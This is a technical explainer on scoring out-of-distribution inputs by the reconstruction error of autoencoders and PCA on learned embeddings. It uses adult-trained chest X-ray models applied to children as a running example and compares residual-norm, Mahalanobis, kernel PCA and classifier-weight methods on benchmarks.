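# Reconstruction-error scoring for out-of-distribution detection with autoencoders on learned embeddings

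## Embeddings, autoencoders and out-of-distribution scores

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the data a model learned from. For example, suppose a hospital uses a model trained on adult chest X-rays, and the model receives a child's X-ray. It cannot decline the image, so it runs the same computation as for any other X-ray and returns a list of findings, with no indication to the radiologist that the patient is a child.

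Imaging models trained on adults often perform worse on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that ran such models on children without adapting them. Eighteen reported a drop in performance, and performance was worst in children aged two and under. Some of the studies share patients, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. For lung nodules, sensitivity (the share of real nodules that the software finds) was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children.

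Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, show one way this happens. They trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on adult chest X-rays and then ran them on healthy children aged ten or less. False alarms were more common in younger children, whichever adult dataset the classifier was trained on. A healthy child's heart fills more of the chest than an adult's does, so it looks enlarged by adult standards. Correcting for differences in image contrast did not help.

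The harm is uneven, though, and an unfamiliar input does not always produce a wrong answer. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, software built for adult films reached a sensitivity of 67.2% on 2,273 paediatric radiographs, and 86.4% when the researchers excluded cardiomegaly and children aged two and under. This kind of detector measures only unfamiliarity, so a person still has to decide what to do with a flagged film.

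### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and the detector should accept them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, and the detector should flag them. The literature distinguishes covariate shifts from semantic shifts. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the categories stay the same, as when the same diseases are imaged with a new scanner or in a new population. In a semantic shift, the distribution of labels, P(Y), changes, typically because a new kind of content appears. For a self-driving car, familiar cars in unfamiliar weather are a covariate shift and a kangaroo is a semantic one. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, point out that a semantic shift also changes P(X), since new objects look different. A high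 score from a detector that uses only inputs therefore doesn't show which kind of shift occurred.

Researchers also grade OOD data by difficulty. Near OOD data resembles the ID data and is hard to separate from it, while far OOD data differs in both content and style. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this range with a medical benchmark.

| ID data | Covariate shift | Near OOD | Far OOD |
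|---|---|---|---|
| Cells from tumour slides | Other imaging devices | Other cancer types, some from dogs | Cervical cells under a different stain |
| Gallbladder surgery, clear view | The same surgery with smoke | Other instruments and operations | Cataract surgery |
| One type of brain MRI | A different scanner | Brains with stroke lesions; CT scans | MRI of the heart or abdomen |

Papers disagree on where the borders between these categories lie. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection with image-and-text models, defines near OOD as semantic shift alone and far OOD as semantic plus covariate shift. By that definition, the CT scans in the bottom row don't belong under near OOD, because they show the same patients with the same diagnoses. Gutbrod and colleagues put them there anyway, arguing that an MRI classifier shouldn't be expected to work on CT. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical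 Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) prefers a separate category, contextual shift, for images of the wrong modality or body part.

A more important question is whether a detector should flag covariate shifts at all. *COOkeD* follows a common convention and counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID, because a good classifier should handle them. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag them, because medical training sets are often too small to produce a classifier that can. The child's X-ray is usually classed as a covariate shift, and the evidence above strongly supports flagging it. It doesn't fit that category neatly, because the correct label for the same image can change too. Doctors accept a larger heart relative to the chest in a child, so proportions that indicate disease in an adult can be healthy in a child. Making a classifier more robust to changes in appearance would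 not fix this.

### From an X-ray to a score

These detectors follow a fixed sequence of steps, illustrated below with a single chest X-ray. The sizes come from an experiment in *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) that uses adult chest X-rays as ID data and children's as shifted data.

1. The film x goes into a frozen backbone, a pretrained image network whose weights the detector never changes. The backbone turns it into an embedding z, here a vector of 384 numbers.
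2. An encoder, a small network, squeezes z down to 128 numbers. This narrow layer is the bottleneck.
3. A decoder, another small network, expands those 128 numbers into a reconstruction ẑ with 384 entries. Encoder and decoder together make up the autoencoder.
4. Subtraction gives the residual, r = z − ẑ, again with 384 entries.
5. A scoring rule turns r into a single number s. The simplest rule is the plain length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
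6. If s exceeds a threshold, the system flags the film.

Only steps 2 and 3 involve training. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to minimize the average of ‖z − ẑ‖², the squared length of the residual, over the embeddings of adult films. The autoencoder can't just copy its input, because 128 numbers can't encode 384 arbitrary ones. But it can use regularities in the embeddings. For example, if two entries of z always rise together in adults, one number in the bottleneck can stand for both. A child's embedding that breaks such a regularity should leave a larger residual. This is an assumption, and much of the later dispute is about when it holds. The procedure needs no diagnoses and no examples of children.

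The hospital can also set the threshold using only adult films. It scores a set of films held out of training, and Di Salvo and colleagues suggest using the 95th percentile of those scores as the cut-off. With 200 held-out films, 190 scores are at or below the cut-off and 10 are above it, so about one new adult film in twenty will trigger a false alarm.

These films need to be held out because training shrinks the residuals of the films it uses. Their scores run lower than those of new adult films, so a threshold based on them would flag more than 5% of adults. Even with held-out films, the threshold is an estimate. With 200 films, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, and with 2,000, from roughly 4% to 6%. The estimated rate no longer applies if the hospital buys a new scanner.

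The 95th-percentile threshold fixes the share of adult films the detector flags, but not the share of films from children. If 10 of 1,000 films come from children, the detector will flag about 50 of the 990 adult films. Even if it also flags all 10 films from children, about five in six alarms will be false.

### Why reconstruct embeddings and not pixels

The autoencoder could reconstruct the X-ray itself, as many anomaly detectors do with images. The main weakness of this approach, according to *Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching for Anomaly Detection* (2021), is that deep models generalise so well that they may reproduce even an anomalous image faithfully. The reconstruction error is then small when it should be large.

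*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister, 2020) examines models that assign each image a likelihood and traces their failures to low-level features, the local patterns that all natural images share. These features dominate the likelihood, so a difference in an object's shape barely changes it. The result applies to autoencoders only by analogy, but squared pixel error has a similar bias because it adds up thousands of small local differences, whether or not they are relevant to what the image shows.

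An embedding is the output of a network that has already learned to represent content. In *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022) measure reconstruction error on features from such a network and report that their method trains and runs efficiently on an ordinary CPU. *FRE* (2022), which extends the idea to locating defects within an image, also reuses a pretrained network to avoid computationally intensive training. The saving in computation is plausible because a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 entries, while the embedding above has 384.

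The drawback is that detection depends on the backbone. If the backbone maps a child's film and an adult's to nearly the same vector, the difference is lost before the input reaches the autoencoder, and no scoring rule can recover it.

### Covariance, principal components and Mahalanobis distance

Arguments about how to score r use a few tools from linear algebra, which can be shown in two dimensions. Suppose the data are the four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their mean is (0, 0), so the variance of each coordinate is its average squared value, (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average of their product, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4, which is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix Σ has 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in the other two.

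Σ also gives the variance of the data along any direction. For a vector v of length one, this variance is vᵀΣv, as Chen (2026) derives in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*. It is 5 along either coordinate axis, 9 along the rising diagonal, where the points (3, 3) and (−3, −3) lie, and 1 along the falling diagonal. Multiplying by Σ turns (1, 1) into (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so neither vector changes direction. Vectors that keep their direction when multiplied by Σ are its eigenvectors, and the factors that scale them, here 9 and 1, are its eigenvalues. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector, and no direction has more variance than the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Data with very unequal eigenvalues are anisotropic.

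Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data onto the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In this example, projecting onto the rising diagonal alone leaves (3, 3) and (−3, −3) unchanged and moves (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the origin. The average squared error is (0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1, which is the eigenvalue of the direction that PCA dropped. Projecting onto the horizontal axis instead would give an average squared error of 5. In general, by the Pythagorean theorem, each point's squared length is the sum of a part that the projection keeps and a part that it loses, so the projection that keeps the most variance also has the smallest average squared error.

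Mahalanobis distance uses the same eigenvectors to measure how unusual a point is. It takes the point's deviation from the mean along each eigenvector, squares it, divides by the variance in that direction, and adds up the results. In symbols, with mean μ, eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ,

d² = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ(x − μ))² / λᵢ = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where the Σ with a subscript means "sum over i" and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A step of given size counts for more in a direction where the data hardly vary. Three new points show how far the possible measures can disagree:

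| New point | Plain distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Length of the PCA residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 18/9 = 2 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8/1 = 8 | 2.83 |
| (30, 30) | 42.43 | 1800/9 = 200 | 0 |

The point (2, −2) is closer to the mean than (3, 3) but has a larger Mahalanobis distance. The point (30, 30) is ten times further out than anything in the data, yet PCA reconstructs it perfectly because it lies on the line PCA projects onto.

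### What a linear autoencoder learns

PCA compresses and reconstructs data as an autoencoder does, and the best reconstruction a linear autoencoder can learn under squared error is the same as PCA's. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, sets out the argument, which goes back to proofs from the 1980s. The embeddings are first centred on their mean. A linear encoder multiplies an embedding z by a matrix W₁ and a linear decoder multiplies the result by W₂, so that ẑ = W₂W₁z. Every reconstruction lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of W₂. The closest point to z in that subspace is its perpendicular projection, so the best W₁ makes W₂W₁ perform that projection. The only remaining choice is the subspace, and PCA finds the one with the least squared projection error.

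The weights needn't match the eigenvectors, because multiplying the bottleneck's numbers by any invertible matrix leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the decoder applies the inverse. When Plaut compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 numbers to 16, the decoder's columns looked entirely different from the principal components. This difference doesn't affect a detector, because r depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. A fully trained linear autoencoder and PCA therefore give the same residual for every input.

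Nonlinear layers break the equivalence with PCA, because the reconstructions can then lie on a curved surface, which Chen describes as a generalisation of PCA's flat one. This may help, since a linear autoencoder responds only to the covariance matrix, whereas a nonlinear one can pick up some of the structure that leaves no trace there. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) includes a proof, for a bottleneck of one unit, that the best linear weights point along the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix whatever else is true of the data. However, an autoencoder that models adult films better does not necessarily detect children's films better.

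### Measuring a detector

Researchers compare scoring rules on ID and OOD test sets using two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. FPR95 is the false positive rate, meaning the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID, when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The 95th-percentile rule is meant to set this same threshold.

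In an invented example, twenty films for adults have scores of 1 to 20, one at each whole number, and five films for children score 8.5, 15.5, 18.5, 24 and 30. There are 100 ways to pair a children's film with an adult one. The children's film scores higher in 8 + 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 81 of them, so the AUROC is 81%. Accepting 95% of the adult films means accepting 19 of the 20, which puts the threshold at 19. Three of the five children's films score below 19 and are accepted too, so the FPR95 is 60% even though the AUROC is 81%.

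If the two highest adult scores are 40 and 50 instead of 19 and 20, the AUROC falls to 77%, but the threshold rises to 40, so every children's film scores below it and the FPR95 is 100%. A few unusual films in the ID data can ruin a detector at its working threshold while barely changing the AUROC, so it is useful to check both metrics. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if we square the plain length of r or apply any other increasing function to it. A new scoring rule can raise the AUROC only by ranking some films differently.

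### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about how to rank residuals. Ndiour and colleagues use the residual's plain length, which treats deviations in all directions alike. Di Salvo and colleagues use its squared Mahalanobis distance, and blame the plain length for the mixed record of reconstruction in embedding space. If the points (3, 3) and (2, −2) from the table were residuals, and the four data points were the residuals of familiar inputs, the two rules would rank these two points in opposite orders. Other researchers combine a residual with another signal, such as a classifier's outputs. Still others skip reconstruction and score an input by its distance from the training embeddings or by how confident a classifier is about it.

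Which of them is right depends largely on where a child's embedding differs from an adult's. If it differs in directions where adult residuals barely vary, dividing by the variance will emphasize the difference. If it differs in directions where adult residuals vary a great deal, dividing by the variance will downplay the difference, and plain length may work better. If it differs only within the surface that the autoencoder reproduces, as (30, 30) did along the diagonal, r is close to zero and no score computed from r will detect the difference.

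## The case for the plain length of the residual

There is a good argument for using the plain length of r as a score, although it may seem crude because it treats all directions alike. The argument starts from the fact that familiar data occupy only a small part of the embedding space.

### Leaving the subspace as the signal

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, measured the embeddings of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, that they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At the layer nearest the output that they tested, each embedding has 512 entries, but the training embeddings span only 85 dimensions. The first 29 principal components hold 99.5% of the variance, and the other 483 directions share the remaining 0.5%.

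The embedding of an unfamiliar input need not stay within those 29 directions. If it pointed in a random direction, about 94% of its squared length would lie outside them (483/512). Real embeddings will fall well short of that, because the same network computes them from the same learned patterns. But the gap between 0.5% and 94% is wide enough that the residual's length could still separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. On this view, it doesn't matter which of the other 483 directions the residual lies along, since familiar data hardly vary along any of them.

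Ndiour and colleagues originally added the residual as a backup to a likelihood score. They fitted Gaussian distributions to the classes within the reduced space and scored new inputs by their likelihood under those distributions. This score can miss an embedding that lies far from the subspace but projects close to the familiar ones. PCA sends the point (2, −2) from the earlier example to the origin, the centre of the data, so only the residual shows that the point is unusual. Ndiour and colleagues called the residual's plain length the feature reconstruction error and found that it sometimes detected unfamiliar images better than the likelihood did.

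### Equal noise in every direction

The plain length also has a statistical justification. Suppose a familiar embedding is a point in the subspace plus noise:

z = μ + Ua + ε.

Here μ is the mean, the k columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, a gives the position within it, and ε is Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in each of the d directions. PCA takes out everything inside the subspace, so r contains only the noise in the other d − k directions. Its probability density is

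p(r) = (2πσ²)^(−(d−k)/2) · exp(−‖r‖² / 2σ²),

and therefore

−log p(r) = ‖r‖² / 2σ² + constant.

This formula depends on the residual only through its length, so the longest residuals are the least probable. Under this model, the squared Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs in the same order, because weighting by the covariance divides the squared residual in every direction by the same σ².

A residual that is improbable for familiar data need not be typical of unfamiliar data, so a full argument needs some model of both. The simplest is that unfamiliar residuals are also Gaussian, with a larger variance τ² that is again equal in all directions. The log of the ratio of the two densities is then

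½ (1/σ² − 1/τ²) ‖r‖² − (d − k) log(τ/σ),

which rises with ‖r‖ because τ is larger than σ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other score computed from r can catch more unfamiliar inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

The chest X-ray example shows how the plain length of the residual adds up many small deviations. With 384 entries and a bottleneck of 128, a linear autoencoder leaves 256 directions for the residual. If σ is 0.1, the squared length of an adult film's residual averages 256 × 0.01 = 2.56, and 95% of adult films fall below about 2.94. If a child's film has the same noise plus a shift of length 1 outside the subspace, the squared length of its residual averages 3.56, and about 98% of such films exceed the 2.94 cut-off, whatever the direction of the shift. A shift spread evenly over all 256 directions moves each by only 0.06, which is less than the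 noise, so no single direction would look unusual even though the total does.

The plain length also has practical advantages. Training an autoencoder already minimizes the average of ‖r‖², so the score is the training objective applied to a single input and requires no further estimation. A weighted score requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has 73,920 distinct numbers for a residual with 384 entries and about 2.1 million for one with 2,048. It then divides by the estimated variances, which is risky where these are small. If the true variance in some direction is 0.01 and a limited sample puts it at 0.002, deviations in that direction count five times too much.

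PCA computes a covariance matrix but uses it only to choose the subspace, so errors in the smallest variances matter less. Ndiour and colleagues (2022) offer some support for this. When they cut their detectors' training data to 20% of the original, the AUROC fell by less than 1% in most cases.

All of this takes for granted that the noise really is equal in the leftover directions, which the advocates of weighting deny.

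### Results that change from layer to layer

The plain length had mixed results in early experiments. Ndiour and colleagues fitted a separate subspace to each class at several layers of a network. They tried both ordinary PCA and kernel PCA, which maps the embeddings nonlinearly into another space before applying PCA, so that the reconstructions can follow a curved surface. The table gives the AUROC of both versions for the CIFAR-10 network, with SVHN (photographed house numbers) and LSUN (scenes) as the OOD data.

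| Layer | SVHN, PCA | SVHN, kernel PCA | LSUN, PCA | LSUN, kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost | 96.7% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Next one in | 48.5% | 92.4% | 65.2% | 87.0% |
| Deepest tested | 77.2% | 98.5% | 95.3% | 99.0% |

At the outermost layer, the PCA residual beats the classifier's highest class probability, which reached 93.4% on SVHN. At the next tested layer inward, the residual does no better than chance. That layer still contains usable information, since a Mahalanobis distance on the whole embedding reached 86.4% there.

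Ndiour and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that PCA suits Gaussian data, and they argue that embeddings are close to Gaussian only near the output. The kernel results fit this explanation. The size of the subspace may also contribute. At the layer with the chance-level result, capturing 99.5% of the variance takes 239 of 256 directions, which leaves few outside the subspace. But this can't be the whole reason, because the deepest layer needs almost as large a share, 463 of 512, and PCA does well there on LSUN.

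The outermost layer is not always the safe choice either. For a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, the PCA residual reached only 76.8% on SVHN at the outermost layer and about 93% at the two deepest. Someone setting up a detector would need to know in advance which layer to use and how much variance to keep. Ndiour and colleagues chose the amount of variance and the kernel's settings using a separate set of OOD images, Tiny ImageNet. A hospital with only adult X-rays has no such set, or at best one that may not resemble the OOD images it later receives.

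The plain length did better in industrial inspection. In the 2022 paper, Ndiour and colleagues took image embeddings from a single layer of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, fitted PCA to those of flawless products, and scored new images by the residual's length. On MVTec, a standard set of photographs of objects and materials with and without defects, the average AUROC was 98.4%, against 99.1% for the best competitor, a much more elaborate method. On magnetic tiles it was 99.2%, the highest of the methods compared. Photographs of one kind of product vary little, so the low-dimensional assumption probably fits best here.

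### When the length cancels the angle

The length of the residual proved less useful at the outermost layer of larger networks. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They reduced its embeddings from 2,048 dimensions to 256 and compared the residuals of ImageNet images with those of four OOD sets: iNaturalist (wildlife), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surface patterns). The lengths for ImageNet and OOD images overlapped so much that they were of little use for telling the two apart.

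Fang, Tao and colleagues later measured this failure in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). With the same type of network and the same four datasets, the plain PCA residual had an average AUROC of 57.5%. On SUN and Places it was about 45%, so the scene images tended to have slightly smaller residuals than the ImageNet images.

Guan and colleagues traced the failure to simple geometry. Write c = z − μ for the embedding after centring. PCA projects c perpendicularly onto the subspace, so c, its projection and the residual form a right triangle with c as the longest side. If θ is the angle between c and its projection, then

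‖r‖ = ‖c‖ · sin θ.

As the low-dimensional argument predicts, the angle tends to be smaller for familiar images than for each of the four OOD sets. But the familiar embeddings are also longer, so the two differences have opposite effects on the product.

A small difference in ‖c‖ can cancel the difference in angle. Guan and colleagues estimate that the average of ‖c‖² is at least 393 for ImageNet images and at most 334 for Places, which corresponds to typical lengths of about 19.8 and 18.3. If a familiar image is at an angle of 24° to the subspace and an unfamiliar one is at 26° (both angles are invented), their residuals have lengths 19.8 × sin 24° ≈ 8.05 and 18.3 × sin 26° ≈ 8.02. The unfamiliar image gets the lower score despite its larger angle.

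Their figures for the other sets also fit this account when put beside the later AUROCs from Fang and colleagues.

| OOD set | Upper estimate of average ‖c‖² (ImageNet: at least 393) | AUROC of the plain PCA residual |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 388 | 87.8% |
| iNaturalist | 370 | 52.0% |
| SUN | 335 | 44.9% |
| Places | 334 | 45.2% |

The residual works where the unfamiliar embeddings may be nearly as long as the familiar ones, and fails where they are clearly shorter. Four sets are too few to establish this pattern. The sets also differ in their angles, and the length estimates rely on an approximation to the skewed distribution of each entry. But the order of the results is what we would expect from the formula.

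Guan and colleagues leave open why familiar embeddings vary more. Their remedy doesn't depend on the cause. They divide the residual's length by the length of the embedding:

ρ = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖z‖.

The ratio ρ equals sin θ multiplied by ‖z − μ‖/‖z‖, so some influence of length remains. Dividing the residual's length by ‖z − μ‖ instead of ‖z‖ would give sin θ exactly. On average, ρ is larger for unfamiliar images, but Guan and colleagues describe the separation as weak and use ρ only in combination with a second score.

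That second score is usually the energy score, which comes from the classifier's logits, the raw class scores f₁, …, f_C before their conversion to probabilities. The combined score is

D = (1 − ρ) · log Σ_c exp(f_c).

The sum is large when at least one class fits the input well, so both factors should be higher for familiar inputs. Multiplying them avoids choosing a weight for each. The product works as intended only while the logarithm is positive, since a negative value would reverse the effect of ρ.

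On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, the extra factor lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 49.5%. Guan and colleagues got their best result with ReAct, a method that caps unusually large entries of the embedding before computing the energy. With ReAct, the extra factor lowered the FPR95 from 31.4% to 18.7% and raised the AUROC from 93.0% to 95.8%. These gains are large but uneven. With the plain energy score, Textures accounts for about two-thirds of the average improvement. Its FPR95 fell from 53.7% to 29.3%, while that of Places fell only from 64.9% to 64.1%.

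Results on the smaller benchmarks are more mixed. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, combining ρ with the energy score reduced the FPR95 from 68.1% to 57.2%. For one trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 rose from 24.7% to 25.2%, although the AUROC improved by a point. The choice of subspace seems to matter little. Performance declined slowly as Guan and colleagues kept fewer dimensions, and the method still worked well when the subspace preserved 70% of the original signal.

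### Kernel PCA on unit-length embeddings

Fang and colleagues also start from the failure of plain PCA, but their full detector, which has four steps, changes the embedding before applying PCA.

1. Divide the embedding by its own length, so that every input lies on a sphere of radius one.
2. Map the result to a longer vector of M numbers, called random Fourier features. With the ResNet-50, M is 4,096.
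3. Subtract the mean of the mapped training embeddings and project onto their leading principal components.
4. Score the input by the plain length of what the projection leaves out.

A simpler version skips step 2 and runs PCA directly on the unit-length embeddings.

The simple version already makes a large difference. On the ImageNet benchmark, unit-length scaling alone raises the average AUROC of the PCA residual from 57.5% to 83.9%. It isn't the same operation as dividing the residual by ‖z‖ at the end, because here the scaling comes before the centring. If m is the mean of the unit-length training embeddings and u is a new one, the squared length after centring is

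‖u − m‖² = 1 + ‖m‖² − 2uᵀm.

After scaling, the centred embeddings still differ in length, but an embedding is now longer the further it points away from the average familiar direction. Length can therefore reinforce the effect of the angle, which it counteracted before scaling.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in a longer version of the work, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection: Non-Linear Kernel Selection and Approximation*. They say that familiar and unfamiliar embeddings have different lengths and therefore different means, so subtracting the familiar mean misplaces the unfamiliar embeddings. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* has since accepted the paper as *Kernel PCA for out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

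This explanation seems incomplete. An unfamiliar group's average squared residual is its spread in the leftover directions plus the squared offset of its mean there. An offset can only increase that average, which should help detection. The smaller spread that Guan and colleagues found is a more likely cause of the poorer detection.

#### What the random features do

Step 2 stands in for a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity between two embeddings that falls from one towards zero as they move apart:

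k(u, v) = exp(−γ ‖u − v‖²).

The number γ sets how quickly it falls. Kernel PCA normally needs the similarity of every pair of training examples, which for ImageNet would mean a table with 1.28 million rows and as many columns. Random Fourier features avoid the table. Each of the M features is

φᵢ(u) = √(2/M) · cos(ωᵢᵀu + bᵢ),

where ωᵢ is a random vector whose entries are Gaussian with variance 2γ, and bᵢ is a random angle between 0 and 2π. For two embeddings, the product of their i-th features is

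(1/M) · [cos(ωᵢᵀ(u − v)) + cos(ωᵢᵀ(u + v) + 2bᵢ)].

The second cosine averages to zero over the random angles, and the first averages to exactly exp(−γ‖u − v‖²) over the random vectors. The sum over thousands of features therefore closely approximates the kernel, so ordinary PCA on the features approximates kernel PCA.

This turns distance into residual length. The principal components are combinations of the mapped training embeddings. If a new embedding is far from all the training embeddings, its similarity to each is near zero, so its mapped vector is nearly perpendicular to the principal components and most of it ends up in the residual. Ordinary PCA lacks this property. A flat subspace through two clusters of familiar embeddings also passes through the empty region between them, and an unfamiliar embedding on that part of the subspace has no residual.

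The method's performance depends heavily on γ. If γ is very small, the method behaves like ordinary PCA. If it's very large, the kernel treats every embedding as dissimilar to all the others, even its familiar neighbours, and PCA can't find any structure. This may explain why the Gaussian kernel without unit-length scaling had an AUROC of only 50.6%. The lengths estimated by Guan and colleagues suggest that the squared distance between two unscaled ImageNet embeddings is typically nearly 800, while the maximum on the unit sphere is 4. With a γ suited to the sphere, the kernel would treat all the unscaled embeddings as unrelated.

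Fang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they chose the kernel by hand and tuned its settings carefully. When they replaced the Gaussian kernel with a Laplacian kernel, which uses the sum of absolute differences, the AUROC fell to 80.6%, below that of unit-length scaling alone.

#### Results without a second score

The 2025 version adds the Nyström method as another way to approximate the kernel, describing an embedding by its similarity to 2,048 chosen training examples, or landmarks. The table gives the FPR95 with the ResNet-50 for the main variants, the energy score, and a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training embeddings.

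| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 95.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% |
| Unit length, then PCA | 67.3% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 8.3% | 58.4% |
| Unit length, random features, PCA | 50.1% | 62.6% | 72.8% | 9.0% | 48.6% |
| Unit length, landmarks, PCA | 38.6% | 43.5% | 57.4% | 13.2% | 38.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.0% | 68.8% | 76.3% | 11.8% | 54.0% |
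| Energy | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% |

The version with random features beats nearest neighbours on every set. It also beats the energy score on average, but only because of Textures. On the other three sets the energy score does slightly better, averaging 60.0% against 61.8% for the residual.

The landmark version is clearly better than both, but nearly all of its improvement comes from information supplied by the classifier, even though the final score is still the length of a residual. Fang and colleagues choose as landmarks the training images on which the classifier is least confident, as measured by its logits. The average FPR95 is 49.9% with landmarks drawn at random, about the same as with random features, and 58.2% with the most confident images.

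The benefit also varies with the backbone. On a vision transformer, the average FPR95 was 51.3% for the random-feature version and 41.9% for the landmark version, compared with 41.0% for the energy score alone. The choice of layer also matters. On the ResNet-50, the random-feature version had an AUROC of 87.5% with embeddings from the last block of layers and 67.4% with those from the first. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ndiour and colleagues, kernel PCA worked best at the deepest layer they tested, but neither study provides a rule that carries over to other networks.

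#### Results in combination

To compare their method directly with that of Guan and colleagues, Fang and colleagues put their residual into the same formula in place of ρ and measured the average FPR95 on ImageNet, again with the ResNet-50. BATS, like ReAct, limits extreme entries of the embedding.

| Classifier-based score | Alone | With ρ | With unit-length PCA | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
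| Highest class probability | 67.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 54.5% |
| Energy | 58.4% | 49.5% | 47.0% | 32.7% |
| BATS | 44.0% | 33.2% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 17.7% |

The choice of residual matters more with some classifier-based scores than with others. Random features improve on ρ by about 17 points with the energy score, 9 with BATS and 8 with the highest class probability. With ReAct, random features improve on ρ by only one point, and unit-length PCA does slightly worse than ρ. The landmark version brings ReAct down to 15.3%, the lowest figure in either paper on this benchmark.

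#### Time and storage

Nearest-neighbour detectors must store all training embeddings and search them for each new input. A projection needs only a matrix and a mean, whose sizes don't depend on the number of training images. Fang and colleagues measured both methods on the same graphics card.

| Detector | Time per input | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| Unit length, then PCA | 0.035 ms | 22 MiB |
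| Random features, 2024 figures | 0.086 ms | 29 MiB |
| Random features, 2025 figures | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |
| Landmarks | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB |

The two sets of figures for random features differ by 64 MiB, which is exactly the space that 4,096 random vectors of 2,048 numbers take at eight bytes per number. The 2024 count covers only the projection matrix and the mean, so the 2025 figure is fairer. Even on that figure, the detector is over 30 times faster than the nearest-neighbour search and needs about 1/220 of the storage. These times exclude running the backbone, which every detector has to do first.

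### A subspace from the classifier's weights

All the methods so far need training embeddings to find the subspace. A hospital that buys a finished model may not have them, since the vendor may be unable to share patient data. ClaFR, introduced in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), instead takes the subspace from the weights of the classifier's last layer.

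The last layer stores one vector of weights per class, and each logit is the dot product of the embedding with one of these vectors, plus a constant. Any part of the embedding perpendicular to all the weight vectors has no effect on the logits. Training doesn't directly reward putting information there, so familiar embeddings plausibly lie mostly in the space the weights span. Wang and colleagues find the main directions of that space with a singular value decomposition, which does for any matrix roughly what eigenvectors do for a covariance matrix. They keep the directions whose singular values make up about 90% of the total.

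ClaFR scales the embedding to unit length and scores it by the length of its projection onto these directions, with a low score meaning unfamiliar. This looks like the opposite of a residual, but it gives the same ranking. If the columns of U are the retained directions, the Pythagorean theorem gives

‖z − UUᵀz‖² = ‖z‖² − ‖Uᵀz‖².

When every embedding has length one, the squared length of the residual is 1 − ‖Uᵀz‖², so the residual gets longer as the projection gets shorter. For example, a projection of length 0.8 leaves a residual of length 0.6. The AUROC and FPR95 are therefore the same whether the detector uses the residual's length or the projection's.

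Without scaling the embeddings to unit length, the length of the residual and the length of the projection can rank inputs differently. An embedding of length 10 with a residual of 3 has a projection of about 9.5, and an embedding of length 4 with a residual of 2 has one of about 3.5. The first looks more unfamiliar by residual, and the second by projection. The equivalence therefore depends on the scaling step, which is carelessly written in the published pseudocode. The pseudocode computes the unit-length embedding but then uses the unscaled symbol in the final line.

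The equivalence also relies on ClaFR not subtracting a mean. After centring, unit-length embeddings no longer have equal lengths, so the same shortcut wouldn't work for the detectors of Fang and colleagues.

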